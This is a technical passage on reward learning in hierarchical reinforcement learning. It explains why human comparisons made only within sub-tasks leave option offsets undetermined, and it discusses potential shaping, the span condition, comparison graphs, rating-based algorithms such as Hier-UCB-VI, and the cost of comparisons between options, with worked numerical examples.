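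Potential shaping is the standard way to produce harmless offsets that vary from step to step. It assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state *s*, and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*. Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_n, the additions are

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_n) − Φ(s_{n−1})] = Φ(s_n) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential except the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If all plans start in the same state and the potential is zero wherever the job ends, every plan gains the same total, −Φ(s₀).

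The same sum applies within an option, so every attempt that starts at *s* and reaches the goal *g* gains Φ(g) − Φ(s), whatever happens in between. This gain is an option offset, and comparing attempts within the option can't reveal it. The offset can differ between options with different goals, but this does no harm because later options cancel the difference.

In the maze, the harmful offset in this table turns World 1 into World 2. The harmless offset is potential shaping with a potential of 2 at the north door and 0 everywhere else.

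| Part of the plan | Harmful change | Harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the north door | 0 | +2 |
| Cross the north room | −2 | −2 |
| Whole northern plan | −2 | 0 |
| Walk to the south door | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the south room | +2 | 0 |
| Whole southern plan | +2 | 0 |

Neither change affects any comparison within a sub-task, and both make the north room worse by 2. The harmless change offsets this on the walk to the door, so the northern plan still earns 5 and the southern plan 3. No single potential could produce the harmful change, because with a potential of zero at the end of the job, the northern plan would require a starting potential of 2 and the southern plan −2.

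The offset is harmless only if the agent adds up rewards to the end of the job. It could mislead an agent that considered only the return of its next option, because the walk to the north door now earns 4 and the walk to the south door earns 2, although the two were equal before.

Skalse and colleagues prove the converse: if a change to the reward adds the same total to every complete run, it must be potential shaping, apart from changes to steps that can never occur. Two runs can follow the same path to a state and then finish differently. Since both runs gain the same total, their endings from that state must also gain equal amounts. The potential of the state is minus that amount.

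When a job has a fixed number of steps, the potential can also depend on time, as in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Adding a constant *c* to the reward at every step is then potential shaping, with a potential of −c times the number of steps left. This does not hold for the two-sentence and five-sentence answers, because they start from the same state with different numbers of steps left, so no single potential fits both.

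Trainers have long added extra rewards to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to rewards that did not come from a potential. They also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy. In a particular environment, a small addition may still leave the best policy unchanged. In World 1, for example, lowering the north room's return by 0.5 and raising the south room's by 0.5 would leave the northern plan ahead by 4.5 to 3.5.

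Demonstrations of the whole task narrow down the reward more than low-level comparisons do. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem about experts who usually choose good actions but vary their choices in a particular random way. If the learner knows how the environment works, unlimited demonstrations from such an expert determine the reward up to potential shaping, which does not change the best policy. Low-level comparisons also fail to rule out offsets that potential shaping cannot produce, and these offsets can change which option is best.

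### How natural are these environments?

An essay with good paragraphs and a wrong thesis is a realistic example. Suppose a labeller compares two versions of the third paragraph, both supporting the same mistaken claim, and picks the clearer one. Other labellers do the same for the rest of the essay. The agent learns to write clear paragraphs, but the thesis does equal harm to both versions in each comparison, so it never affects which one the labeller picks. Choosing a thesis is like choosing a door in the maze, because it determines what all the later paragraphs have to argue.

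Length is another example. If labellers compare only drafts with the same number of words, their answers can't show whether readers would have preferred a shorter one. Plans for many jobs also differ in length, because the job ends as soon as the agent succeeds or fails.

Exact cancellation is less realistic. A wrong thesis will usually leave some trace in the paragraphs, because one draft may quote evidence selectively while another admits that the evidence is weak. A labeller who prefers the honest draft reveals something about the value of accuracy. Whether such traces are enough depends on the case. *Challenges with Partial Observability of Human Evaluators in Reward Learning* (2024) studies a related problem, in which people see only part of what an agent does. In some of its examples, a good model of what people believe about the hidden part removes all ambiguity about returns, but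 in others some ambiguity always remains.

Weak traces can also take a long time to detect. Suppose the careful version of a paragraph has a return 1 higher than the careless one if the thesis is right, and 1.01 higher if it is wrong. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the careful version wins 73.1 per cent of the time in the first case and 73.3 per cent in the second. That gap would reach twice the standard error after about 200,000 comparisons. If the difference in return were 1.1 instead of 1.01, about 2,000 would be enough.

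## When are comparisons within sub-tasks enough?

Comparisons within sub-tasks are enough when whatever makes one plan better than another also varies between attempts at the same sub-task. In the example of the two arguments, care varies between attempts but the topic does not. For linear rewards, this condition can be stated exactly.

### The span condition

Suppose a person has compared *n* pairs of attempts, with both attempts in each pair from the same sub-task. Let d_i be the difference in features between the two attempts in pair *i*. Under the Bradley-Terry model, unlimited answers about that pair determine the difference in return, θ · d_i. A plan's features are the sum of its sub-tasks' features when each sub-task is carried out as well as possible. Let D be the difference in features between two plans. The sign of θ · D determines which plan is better.

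Sometimes D is a combination of the compared differences, so that D = c₁d₁ + … + c_n d_n for some numbers c₁, …, c_n. Then

θ · D = c₁(θ · d₁) + … + c_n(θ · d_n).

The agent has the value of every term on the right, so it can compute the gap between the plans. The span of the compared differences is the set of all such combinations.

If D lies outside the span, there is a vector *v* with v · d_i = 0 for every compared pair but v · D ≠ 0. Adding *tv* to the weights leaves the probability of every answer unchanged but changes the gap between the plans by t(v · D). Some value of *t* reverses the order of the plans, so the agent can't tell which plan is better unless it knows something else about the weights.

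In the original example, the features are [care, A, B] and every compared pair differs by [1, 0, 0]. The careful drafts of A and B differ by [0, 1, −1], which is not a multiple of [1, 0, 0]. Taking *v* = [0, 1, −1] and *t* = −2 turns the weights of World 1, [1, 2, 0], into those of World 2, [1, 0, 2].

Yan and Lipton give a related condition under the heading "Sufficiency of low-level feedback". Low-level comparisons are enough if the set of differences in expected features between pairs of sub-policies contains the set of such differences between pairs of high-level policies. Regret then falls in proportion to N_l^(−1/2), where N_l is the number of low-level comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve the regret.

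Their first set, however, includes pairs of sub-policies from different sub-tasks. When there is only one high-level choice, as in the proof of their Proposition 1, these pairs always meet the condition. For comparisons within sub-tasks, the first set can include only pairs from the same sub-task, but it need not contain D itself, because a combination of its members is enough.

### Learning what a source is worth

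Suppose readers judge a report by its care and the number of sources it cites, and the topic makes no other difference. Drafts of A cite four or five sources, and drafts of B cite two or three. The features are now [care, sources].

The person compares two careful drafts of A, one with five sources and one with four. Their features differ by [0, 1], so we can infer the value of one source from the answers. If the person prefers the longer list 62 per cent of the time, a source is worth about 0.5. The best draft of A has two more sources than the best draft of B, a difference of [0, 2], so A is better by 1. If the person had preferred the shorter list 62 per cent of the time, each source would lower a draft's value by 0.5. The best draft of A would then have four sources and the best draft of B two, so B would be better by 1.

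The agent has chosen between A and B although nobody compared a draft of A with a draft of B. It also didn't need a comparison within B to learn the value of a source. The same reasoning applies to an option that people have never judged, as long as its features differ from other options' features only in ways whose value the agent has learned elsewhere.

Different sub-tasks can also supply different parts of the answer. If drafts of A varied only in sources and drafts of B only in diagrams, neither set of comparisons would determine a gap of two sources and one diagram, but both sets together would. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows something similar for whole environments. Even unlimited feedback in one environment leaves some ambiguity about the reward, but other environments can supply the missing constraints.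 The paper's teaching method therefore picks environments first, then questions within each one. With the same amount of feedback, it led to lower regret in new environments than spreading the questions uniformly.

Variation in the right feature is not always enough, because features can vary together. Suppose every careful draft also cites one more source than the careless draft of the same argument. All the compared differences are [1, 1], so the answers determine only the combined value of care and a source. If that value is 1.5, care could be worth 1 and a source 0.5, which makes A better by 1, or care could be worth 2 and a source −0.5, which makes B better by 1. The trainers would need some pairs in which care and the number of sources do not rise together.

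*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt et al., 2026) proves that as few as *p* + 1 well-chosen attempts are enough to learn the weights of *p* features, if the reward is linear and we know exactly how strongly the person prefers one attempt to another. This result allows any attempt to be compared with any other. If the attempts are spread over *k* sub-tasks and compared only within them, at least *p* + *k* are needed, because *m* attempts at one sub-task give at most *m* − 1 independent differences.

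### When attempts barely differ

The span condition concerns unlimited data. With limited data, a plan difference can lie inside the span and still be very hard to estimate.

Suppose the value of a source is the only unknown weight, and the person's preferences are close to even. After *N* comparisons of drafts that differ by δ sources, the standard error of the difference in return is about 2/√N. To get the gap between two plans that differ by two sources, the agent multiplies its estimate by 2/δ, and this multiplies the error too. The standard error of the gap is therefore

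(2/δ) × (2/√N) = 4/(δ√N).

For a standard error of 0.5, *N* has to be about 64/δ².

| Difference between compared drafts, in sources | Error multiplied by | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 16 |
| 1 | 2 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 256 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 6,400 |

A difference of 0.1 could arise if the programmer counted a passing mention as a tenth of a source. In the last row, regret still falls in proportion to N_l^(−1/2), but from a much higher starting point. The number of comparisons needed grows without limit as the difference shrinks towards zero, and no number is enough when the difference is zero, which is the case Yan and Lipton's proposition describes.

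Trainers can learn more from comparisons by choosing pairs well. Generating answers with a language model costs much less than having people label them, so Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, generate a large pool of answers to each prompt and ask people to label only the most informative pairs. To choose the pairs, they calculate an information matrix, which measures how precisely a set of comparisons would determine each combination of the model's parameters, and give priority to the combinations that most affect the final policy. In their experiments, including two with language models, this made better use of labels than common ways of choosing pairs. In the example, the method would favour pairs with very different numbers of sources. But it compares only answers to the same prompt, so it can't vary a feature that the prompt fixes.

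### Options without shared features

At the other extreme, behaviours share no features, and each has its own unknown return. The comparisons then form a graph, with a point for each behaviour and a line between any two that people have compared. If people have compared *x* with *y* and *y* with *z*, adding the two differences in return gives the difference between *x* and *z*, so the agent can compare any two behaviours joined by a chain of lines. This is the span condition when each behaviour has its own feature.

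*ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (2021) states the classical result that the Bradley-Terry model is identifiable if and only if this graph is connected. One constant shared by all the returns remains unknown, but it is harmless.

Comparisons within sub-tasks leave the graph in separate pieces, at least one per option, and each piece has its own unknown constant, called the option offset. If the comparisons within each option connect all its attempts, *k* options form *k* pieces, and joining them takes at least *k* − 1 links between options. The links don't have to involve the best attempts. If the person compares a careless draft of A with a careless draft of B, the agent can work out how the careful drafts compare by adding what it has already learned about how much care improves each one.

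The precision of the result depends on the whole chain of comparisons. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) treats the graph as an electrical network in which an edge with *m* comparisons has resistance 1/*m*. The main part of its bound on the error in comparing two behaviours grows with the square root of the effective resistance between them, and another part depends on how well connected the graph is overall.

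Resistances along a single chain add up. If a chain runs from the best draft of A to the best draft of B through 100 comparisons within A, 25 between the options and 100 within B, its total resistance is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.06. If preferences are close to even, the standard error is about 2 × √0.06, or 0.49. Unlimited comparisons within A and B would reduce it only to 0.40, because the 25 comparisons between the options would still contribute a resistance of 0.04. With no comparisons between the options, the resistance is infinite.

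The link must also produce mixed results. If drafts of A won all 25 comparisons, the best-fitting gap would be infinite, because a larger gap would always make that result more likely. The usual estimate exists only if a chain of wins leads from each behaviour to every other.

### Comparing fragments of every kind

Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.8 that comparisons of every possible fragment determine the reward of each possible step. The graph also shows why this is true. The empty fragment has a return of zero and a direct link to every other fragment, so comparisons with it fix the level of each reward as well as the differences.

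Such comparisons would distinguish the two worlds in the original example. If the return is spread evenly, each step of a careful draft of A earns 0.75 in World 1 and 0.25 in World 2. A person who follows the Bradley-Terry model would prefer one of these steps to nothing 68 per cent of the time in World 1 and 56 per cent in World 2. But it's hard to say what a person should imagine when comparing a quarter of a draft with no writing.

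Theorem 3.9 covers only comparisons of complete runs, which leave the harmless kind of potential shaping undetermined. The graph of complete runs is connected, so only one constant remains unknown and the best plan can be identified. In the two-argument example, a complete run is a finished report, and the theorem requires comparisons between reports on A and reports on B.

Neither theorem applies to comparisons within sub-tasks, because these comparisons lack the empty fragment used in the first and the links between plans used in the second. An experiment by Larian and colleagues is consistent with this. They examined which rewards remained possible after unlimited feedback of different kinds in a small environment. Free comparisons left the smallest set of possible rewards, while corrections, in which a person improves an attempt from the same starting state, left a larger one.

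### Wrong features and learned features

The example with sources assumes that each extra source adds as much reward as the last, that a source is worth the same in both arguments, and that nothing else about the topic affects the reward. The person's answers can test some of these assumptions.

Suppose first that extra sources have diminishing value. Comparisons within A show the value of a fifth source, and comparisons within B show the value of a third. If the two values differ, the agent can tell that the linear model is wrong. But the difference in value between five sources and three also depends on the fourth source, and no pair of drafts shows what that is worth. The linear model supplied this value by assuming that all sources are worth the same. If some drafts of A cited only three sources, the person could compare them with five-source drafts of A, and the agent would no longer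 need that assumption.

A missing feature that is constant within each option is harder to detect. Suppose a source is worth 0.5, but B also earns 2 points for reasons unrelated to care or sources. B is then better by 1, while the model predicts that A is better by 1. Further comparisons within sub-tasks only make the agent more certain of this wrong prediction.

Adding features for the topic would correct the model. But with the features [care, sources, A, B], the best drafts differ by [0, 2, 1, −1], which is outside the span, so the agent could no longer choose between them. The agent can choose only by assuming that the options have no offsets beyond those its features explain, and comparisons within a sub-task cannot test that assumption.

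A neural network has no fixed list of features, but a local version of the span condition still applies. Han, Goyal and Ma replace each feature difference with a gradient, which describes how the predicted difference between two answers responds to small changes in the network's parameters. Comparisons can determine the parameters only along directions in the span of these gradients. The gap between two options is identifiable, at least for small changes around the true parameters, if its gradient lies in that span.

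Comparisons within sub-tasks do not determine an option's offset if the network can raise its predictions for every attempt at that option without changing anything else. The network may still have learned the value of a source from A and applied it correctly to B, but that transfer comes from the architecture and training method, and the person's answers do not confirm it.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report that, in practice, designers need far more than the minimum number of comparisons because they usually don't know whether the reward is linear in the features or which comparisons would be best. The researchers' guarantee for more general models requires a chain of comparisons between the attempts and does not extend to attempts outside the data.

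### Choosing while several rewards remain possible

The agent may know limits on the reward even when it can't identify the best option. In the two-argument example, every draft's return lies between 0 and 4. Suppose the best attempt at A beats the worst by 1. The worst earns at least 0, so the best earns between 1 and 4. If the same holds for B, the best attempt at A could be up to 3 better or 3 worse than the best attempt at B, so the agent can't tell from these limits which argument to choose.

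Comparisons within sub-tasks are enough to identify a best option only if the attempts at one option cover the whole scale. On a scale from 0 to 4, if the best attempt at option A earns 4 more than the worst, it must earn 4, and option B cannot do better. If the difference is 3.5, the best attempt at A earns at least 3.5. B may still be better, but an agent that chooses A loses at most 0.5.

Lazzati and Metelli turn this kind of reasoning into a general rule in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For each possible decision, the agent finds the largest loss it could suffer under any reward function that fits the feedback, then chooses the decision with the smallest such loss. That loss measures how little the feedback helps with the decision. Most existing methods instead select one reward function that fits the feedback and treat it as the true one.

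Their example is a simulated person's preferences between two ways of driving along a road. After six pieces of feedback, the difference in return could be anywhere between −0.62 and 1.02. The rule estimates the difference as the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. The true value was 0.39. An arbitrary reward function that fits the feedback could give an estimate that is wrong by as much as 1.64. If the task were to choose between the two ways of driving, the rule would select the first, because choosing it loses at most 0.62, while choosing the second could lose 1.02.

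The same rule applies to A and B. When the gap could be anything from −3 to 3, the agent's best strategy is to toss a coin, with an expected loss of up to 1.5. When the attempts at A differ by 3.5 and those at B by 1, the gap lies between −0.5 and 3. Always choosing A then loses at most 0.5, and choosing it six times out of seven reduces the worst expected loss to about 0.43.

The rule favours A because A's worst attempt is so much worse than its best, and no attempt can earn less than 0. It therefore tends to favour options that are easy to do badly. This is sound if 0 really is the lowest possible return, but not if a programmer picked the scale for convenience. The rule also ignores how likely each possible reward is, so an agent with good reason to expect B to be better might earn more on average by choosing B. The guarantee holds only if the true reward is among those the agent considers,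 which it may not be if the features leave out something that readers value.

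## Why do numerical ratings avoid the problem?

A person who rates a draft judges it by itself, so the option offset does not cancel. If the careful draft of A gets a 3, the agent is in World 1, and if it gets a 1, World 2. An agent that knew nothing about the two worlds could have a person rate both careful drafts and then choose the argument with the higher rating.

Imprecise ratings slow this down but do not prevent it. Suppose each rating has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent chooses A if the average rating of its careful draft is above 2. The agent makes the wrong choice 16 per cent of the time after one rating, 2.3 per cent after four and 0.1 per cent after nine.

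### Learning both levels from ratings

Yan and Lipton use ratings in Hier-UCB-VI, which learns the high-level policy and the sub-policies together. It adapts UCB-VI, a standard algorithm for ordinary MDPs that relies on optimism. The agent estimates the value of each choice as the highest that its data still make plausible, then takes the choice with the highest estimate. Either the choice is good, or the agent learns that its estimate was too high and lowers it.

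One episode is one attempt at the whole job, and it has four steps:

1. The agent makes an optimistic estimate of the best return it could get from each sub-task it has tried. Any option it has never tried gets the highest value possible for the whole job, H_h × H_l.
2. It plans backwards from the last option. The value of an option is the optimistic return of its sub-task plus the optimistic value of its goal state.
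3. It carries out the job, taking the option with the highest value each time and following its current sub-policy.
4. The person rates the steps of each sub-task. The agent uses these ratings to improve the sub-policy, adding a bonus κ if the sub-task ended in its goal state. The sum of the ratings, without the bonus, is the reward for choosing the option.

The estimate in step 1 must be at least as high as the best possible return, although the agent has seen only imperfect attempts. Let R_n be the regret of the sub-task's learner after *n* attempts, counting the loss of κ whenever an attempt misses the goal. Then

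best return = average return + R_n/n − κ × (average probability of missing the goal).

R_n is unknown to the agent, but learning algorithms such as UCB-VI have a proven upper limit on it. Hier-UCB-VI computes its estimate from that limit and the number of misses observed, plus a margin for chance. The limit grows more slowly than *n*, so the estimate approaches the true value as *n* grows.

In step 2, the agent plans as if every option ended in its goal state. It could instead use past attempts to estimate where each option leads, but those records go out of date as the sub-policies improve. Assuming success keeps the high-level problem fixed during training. The assumption is wrong while sub-policies still miss their goals, and the bonus has to be large enough to make up for this.

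### Why the bonus is so large

For a job of five sub-tasks with twenty steps each, the most the agent can earn is 100, and κ must be at least 2 × 5 × 20 = 200. The factor of 2 comes from two kinds of loss that the proof counts when a sub-policy misses its goal:

- The state it reached may be worse than the goal state, even if the agent does everything right from there. This loss is at most 100.
- The agent's plan used an optimistic value for the goal state, which may have been further from the truth than its value for the state it reached. This adds at most another 100.

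If the sub-policy misses with probability *q*, the two losses together average at most 200*q*. A bonus of 200 also adds 200*q* to the regret within the sub-task, so low regret there guarantees that misses do little harm to the rest of the job. With a bonus of only 20, a 1 per cent chance of missing would add 0.2 to the sub-task's regret, while the proof would have to allow for an average loss of 2.

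The figure of 200 is conservative. Only 80 steps remain after the first sub-task, so a miss can't reduce the later reward by more than 80. Yan and Lipton also allow a larger bonus in case 2 × H_h × H_l is not enough to make the best sub-policy reach its goal every time.

### Errors add up but do not multiply

Yan and Lipton's Theorem 1 limits the total regret over all episodes. Let N_j be the number of times the agent has tried sub-task *j*, and U_j the upper limit on its regret there. With high probability,

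total regret ≤ Õ( Σ_j [ U_j + H_h × H_l × √N_j ] ).

The sum runs over all distinct sub-tasks, and Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The second term allows for chance. An agent that learns every sub-task well therefore learns the whole job well, and needs only low-level ratings.

The theorem adds the errors from different sub-tasks. If each of five sub-tasks falls 0.5 short, the whole job falls 2.5 short. If each sub-task instead doubled the error carried over from the one before and added its own 0.5, the total would be 15.5.

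Yan and Lipton contrast this result with a worry from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), in which Leike, Krueger and colleagues called it an important open question whether errors accumulate. Leike and colleagues, however, were asking about a chain of evaluators, in which a person trains an agent with help from a simpler agent. For example, the simpler agent might summarise the plot of a novel so that the person can judge the agent that wrote it. The simpler agent's mistakes could then cause larger mistakes in the next agent.

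Theorem 1 assumes that the ratings are right on average, so it does not cover ratings that are consistently too high or too low. If the ratings of each sub-task are wrong by up to *e* in total, the agent's estimate for a plan can be wrong by up to H_h × e, and it may choose a plan that is up to 2 × H_h × e worse than the best. These errors still only add up across sub-tasks, but more episodes do not reduce them.

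### How fast the agent learns

If the agent uses UCB-VI to learn each sub-task, Yan and Lipton's bound on total regret over *K* episodes becomes

Õ( H_l^(3/2) × √(S × A × M × H_h × K) + H_h × H_l × √(M × H_h × K) ).

Here *S* is the largest number of states in any sub-task, *A* is the number of actions, and *M* is the number of different sub-tasks. Sub-tasks that work the same way, such as crossing two rooms with the same layout, count as one. Total regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, *K*, so quadrupling *K* halves the average regret per episode.

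The first term seems too small. It uses UCB-VI's bound for rewards between 0 and 1, but the bonus raises the maximum total reward for a sub-task from H_l to H_l + 2 × H_h × H_l. UCB-VI's bound grows in proportion to that maximum, so the first term should be about 2 × H_h + 1 times as large, or 11 times as large for a job with five sub-tasks. Regret still grows with the square root of *K*.

UCB-VI also needs a reward for every step, so a person would have to rate a 100-word argument word by word. One score for the finished argument would be easier to give. In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025) study an agent that receives a single score from 0 to *K* − 1 at the end of each episode, where *K* is now the number of possible scores. ("Multi-level" refers to these scores, not to a hierarchy.) They prove that regret again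 grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, although the constant in their bound grows exponentially with the permitted size of the reward weights. They also assume the agent already knows how the environment responds to its actions.

A method like this could train the sub-policies in a hierarchy, with one score per sub-task. For the high-level choice to also be right, the scores would have to add up to the value of the whole task. For example, a paragraph scored 4 would have to be worth as much as two paragraphs scored 2.

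### When does hierarchy beat flat learning?

A person who can rate every step could also train a flat agent (one without a hierarchy) by rating a long run one stretch at a time and having the agent add up the ratings. The case for hierarchy is therefore that it may need fewer episodes.

Whether the hierarchical bound is smaller than the flat one depends mostly on how often sub-tasks repeat. UCB-VI's bound for a flat agent is about H^(3/2) × √(S_flat × A × K), where S_flat is the number of states in the whole environment. With the correction for the bonus, the main term of the hierarchical bound is about 2 × √(S × M / S_flat) times as large. In a maze of 400 identical rooms with 25 squares each, where an agent can enter by any of four doors and head for any of the four, there are 16 different sub-tasks. The hierarchical bound is then about 0.4 times the flat one. If every room had its own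 layout, there would be 6,400 sub-tasks, and the hierarchical bound would be about eight times the flat one.

Other algorithms have their own conditions. Drappo, Restelli and Metelli (2024), in *A Provably Efficient Option-Based Algorithm for both High-Level and Low-Level Learning*, alternate between the levels, holding one fixed while the agent learns the other. They compare their upper bound on regret with the least regret that any flat algorithm can guarantee. The ratio is at most

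C_L × √(O × d / (A × H)) + C_H × √(O × α³),

where *O* is the number of options, *d* is the average number of options used per episode, and α is the length of the longest option as a share of the job. C_L and C_H are large if the agent rarely visits the states that the best policy would visit. With four options, four actions and five sub-tasks of twenty steps, the ratio is 0.40 if both coefficients are 1, but 1.2 if both are 3. The guaranteed advantage of hierarchy is then gone.

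*Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that learns both levels in parallel, as in Hier-UCB-VI. The agent already knows the rewards, so it needs no human ratings and has to learn only how the environment responds. The paper's bound on the number of episodes is lower than the bound for flat learning if the square of the sub-task's length is less than the number of high-level states. If each room in the maze takes ten steps, for example, there must be more than 100 rooms for the bound to be lower. This condition is not needed when the total reward per episode is at most 1, such as a single reward of 1 for reaching the exit.

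In experiments with mazes of that second kind, the flat algorithm became too slow to run at 11 by 11 rooms, while the hierarchical one handled 18 by 18. In small mazes, the hierarchical algorithm took longer to confirm that its policy was good enough, but it found such a policy in fewer episodes.

### Reachable goals and good goals

Hier-UCB-VI assumes that each goal has a sub-policy that reaches it with certainty. Jonsson and colleagues show how a plan can fail without this kind of assumption. Suppose a sub-task has two possible end states, one worth 1 and the other 0.99. A sub-policy that always reaches the second is almost optimal for the sub-task, but it leaves the agent in a different state from the best sub-policy, and the rest of the plan may fail. They give general conditions that rule this out, but in every example they know of that meets them, the best sub-policy ends in a single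 state with certainty.

The assumption is reasonable for a maze but awkward for an essay. If the state is the full text so far, a goal state is one exact text, so the sub-policy has no choice of wording. It has a choice only if the state at the end of a sub-task is less detailed, such as a list of the arguments made so far. But then we have to assume that the wording of one argument never affects the value of the next.

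The goals must also be worth reaching. If the trainers have several ways to divide up the job, Yan and Lipton suggest choosing among them optimistically, the same way the agent chooses options. The agent then does nearly as well as it could with the best division. This takes extra episodes, and it does not help if all the divisions are poor.

### What happens if each sub-task is graded on its own curve?

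Ratings solve the problem only if a 3 means the same thing in every sub-task. It doesn't if the person grades on a curve, like a teacher who marks each essay against others on the same topic. Suppose the person rates drafts of the two arguments this way, so that each draft's rating is its return minus the average return for its argument.

| Draft | Return in World 1 | Return in World 2 | Rating on a curve, both worlds |
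|---|---|---|---|
| A, careful | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, careless | 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| B, careful | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| B, careless | 0 | 2 | −0.5 |

The ratings are now the same in both worlds, so the agent cannot tell the worlds apart, just as with comparisons. More generally, suppose the rating of a draft *x* in sub-task *j* is G(x) + c_j, where the agent does not know c_j. Raising every return in the sub-task by some amount and lowering c_j by the same amount leaves all the ratings unchanged. The proof for comparisons then applies, so no learner can guarantee an expected regret below half the bonus.

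The ratings need a common zero, but it does not have to be the true one. If the person rates everything 1 too high, every plan with five sub-tasks gains 5, so the order of those plans stays the same. The order can change if some plans have more sub-tasks than others. Small differences between the zeros may also be harmless. The careful drafts of A and B differ by 2, so the agent still chooses correctly if the two zeros differ by less than 2. In a longer job, though, the differences can add up over the sub-tasks.

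The ratings also need a common unit. If the person rated drafts of A at a quarter of their true return, the careful draft of A would get 0.75 in World 1 and rank below the careful draft of B, which would get 1.

Money can provide a common unit. Whitfill argues that ordinary rating scales do not, since a response rated 5 out of 5 is not five times as good as one rated 1. In one of his experiments, labellers said how much they would pay to improve responses to three prompts, and which of two models they preferred overall. Training on the amounts picked the preferred model in 90 per cent of cases, compared with 83 per cent for training on comparisons. This suggests that the amounts were fairly consistent across prompts.

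But his labellers priced the improvement from one response to another, so the option offset cancels, just as it does in a comparison. To choose between A and B, the agent would need to know how much the person would pay for a draft of each rather than have no report.

### How consistent are human ratings?

Ratings vary between people and from one round to the next. *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability* reviews strong evidence that some essay raters are much more severe than others. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* adds that individual raters struggle to stay consistent between rounds. Feedback also depends on how people are asked for it. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that ratings and rankings of the same responses can imply contradictory preferences in about 60 per cent of cases, partly because people give more ties when they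 rate than when they rank.

A severe rater does little harm if they rate drafts of both A and B, because the severity affects both equally. If one person rates all the drafts of A and another rates all the drafts of B, the difference in severity becomes an option offset. Trainers can avoid this by giving each rater a mixture of sub-tasks. Scores can be worth collecting even when raters' scales differ arbitrarily. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) presents methods that use such scores and always do better than methods that use only the rankings.

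Mixing raters does not help if the same person uses a different standard for each sub-task, and there are signs that standards depend on the task. *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* applied one rating method to two creativity tests. Differences between raters accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in scores on one test and 57 per cent on the other. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that AI judges' sensitivity to differences in quality, compared with people's, also depends on the task, and that larger models are not consistently closer to people.

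A rater's standards can also shift during training. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues found in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) that whether people give positive or negative feedback on a decision depends on how the learner currently behaves. An agent in a hierarchy practises some options more than others. If the rater expects more of the most practised options, the ratings for those options fall relative to the rest. The agent may then drop an option because it has become good at it.

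Trainers can't rule out these problems by checking that raters agree. *Rating the Raters* (2026) found high agreement among AI raters even on scales whose steps were out of order. Two people who both graded on a curve would agree on every draft in the table, but the agent still could not work out which argument to choose.

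## Which further comparisons supply the missing information, and what do they cost?

If people can compare behaviours but not rate them, trainers can still get the missing information by asking them to compare different options. The simplest comparison is between a draft of option A and a draft of option B. Trainers can also ask people to compare outlines of two whole plans, but then people have to imagine how well the agent will carry out each step.

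### Comparing short behaviours from different options

The careful drafts of A and B differ in return by 2, so a person who compares them picks the better one 88.1 per cent of the time. If the agent follows the majority of several answers, it rarely makes a mistake.

| Comparisons of careful A with careful B | Chance of choosing the wrong argument | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (coin toss) | 50% | 1.00 |
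| 1 | 11.9% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 3.9% | 0.08 |
| 5 | 1.4% | 0.03 |

These comparisons stay within the person's reading limit because neither draft is longer than one sub-task. If there are more options, the trainers need enough of these comparisons to connect the separate pieces of the comparison graph.

The agent then knows the return of every option up to a single constant *c*, which it may have mistakenly added to all of them. If every attempt ends in its goal state, the agent overestimates the return of a plan with *m* options by *m* × *c*. This error can do harm only if plans differ in their number of options.

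Suppose one plan has a single option worth 3, and another has two options worth 2 each, for a total of 4. If the agent underestimates every option by 1.5, it values the first plan at 1.5 and the second at 1, so it chooses the worse plan. Comparing one option with another cannot correct this, because the agent underestimates both by the same amount. One accurate rating of any attempt would correct it. So would comparing the first plan's option with the second plan's two options in sequence, if the person can read that much.

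When all plans are equally long, the trainers can leave out some of the links. In the maze with a north door and a south door, the agent has to compare the two walks with each other and the two rooms with each other, but never a walk with a room, so two links are enough for the four sub-tasks. Of the two, the link between the rooms shows which route is better.

Comparing the two whole routes directly would be more efficient here, if the person could judge them. The standard error of the gap between the routes is about 0.22 after 200 direct comparisons, compared with about 0.37 after 100 comparisons of the walks and 100 of the rooms.

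### When one side nearly always wins

To add up differences from several sub-tasks, the agent needs to know the size of each difference as well as which behaviour is better. Comparisons are a poor way to measure large differences, because the better behaviour wins almost every time. The last column of this table gives the number of comparisons needed to measure the difference with a standard error of 0.5.

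| Difference in return | Chance that the worse behaviour wins | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 38 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 226 |
| 6 | 0.25% | about 1,600 |
| 8 | 0.03% | about 11,900 |

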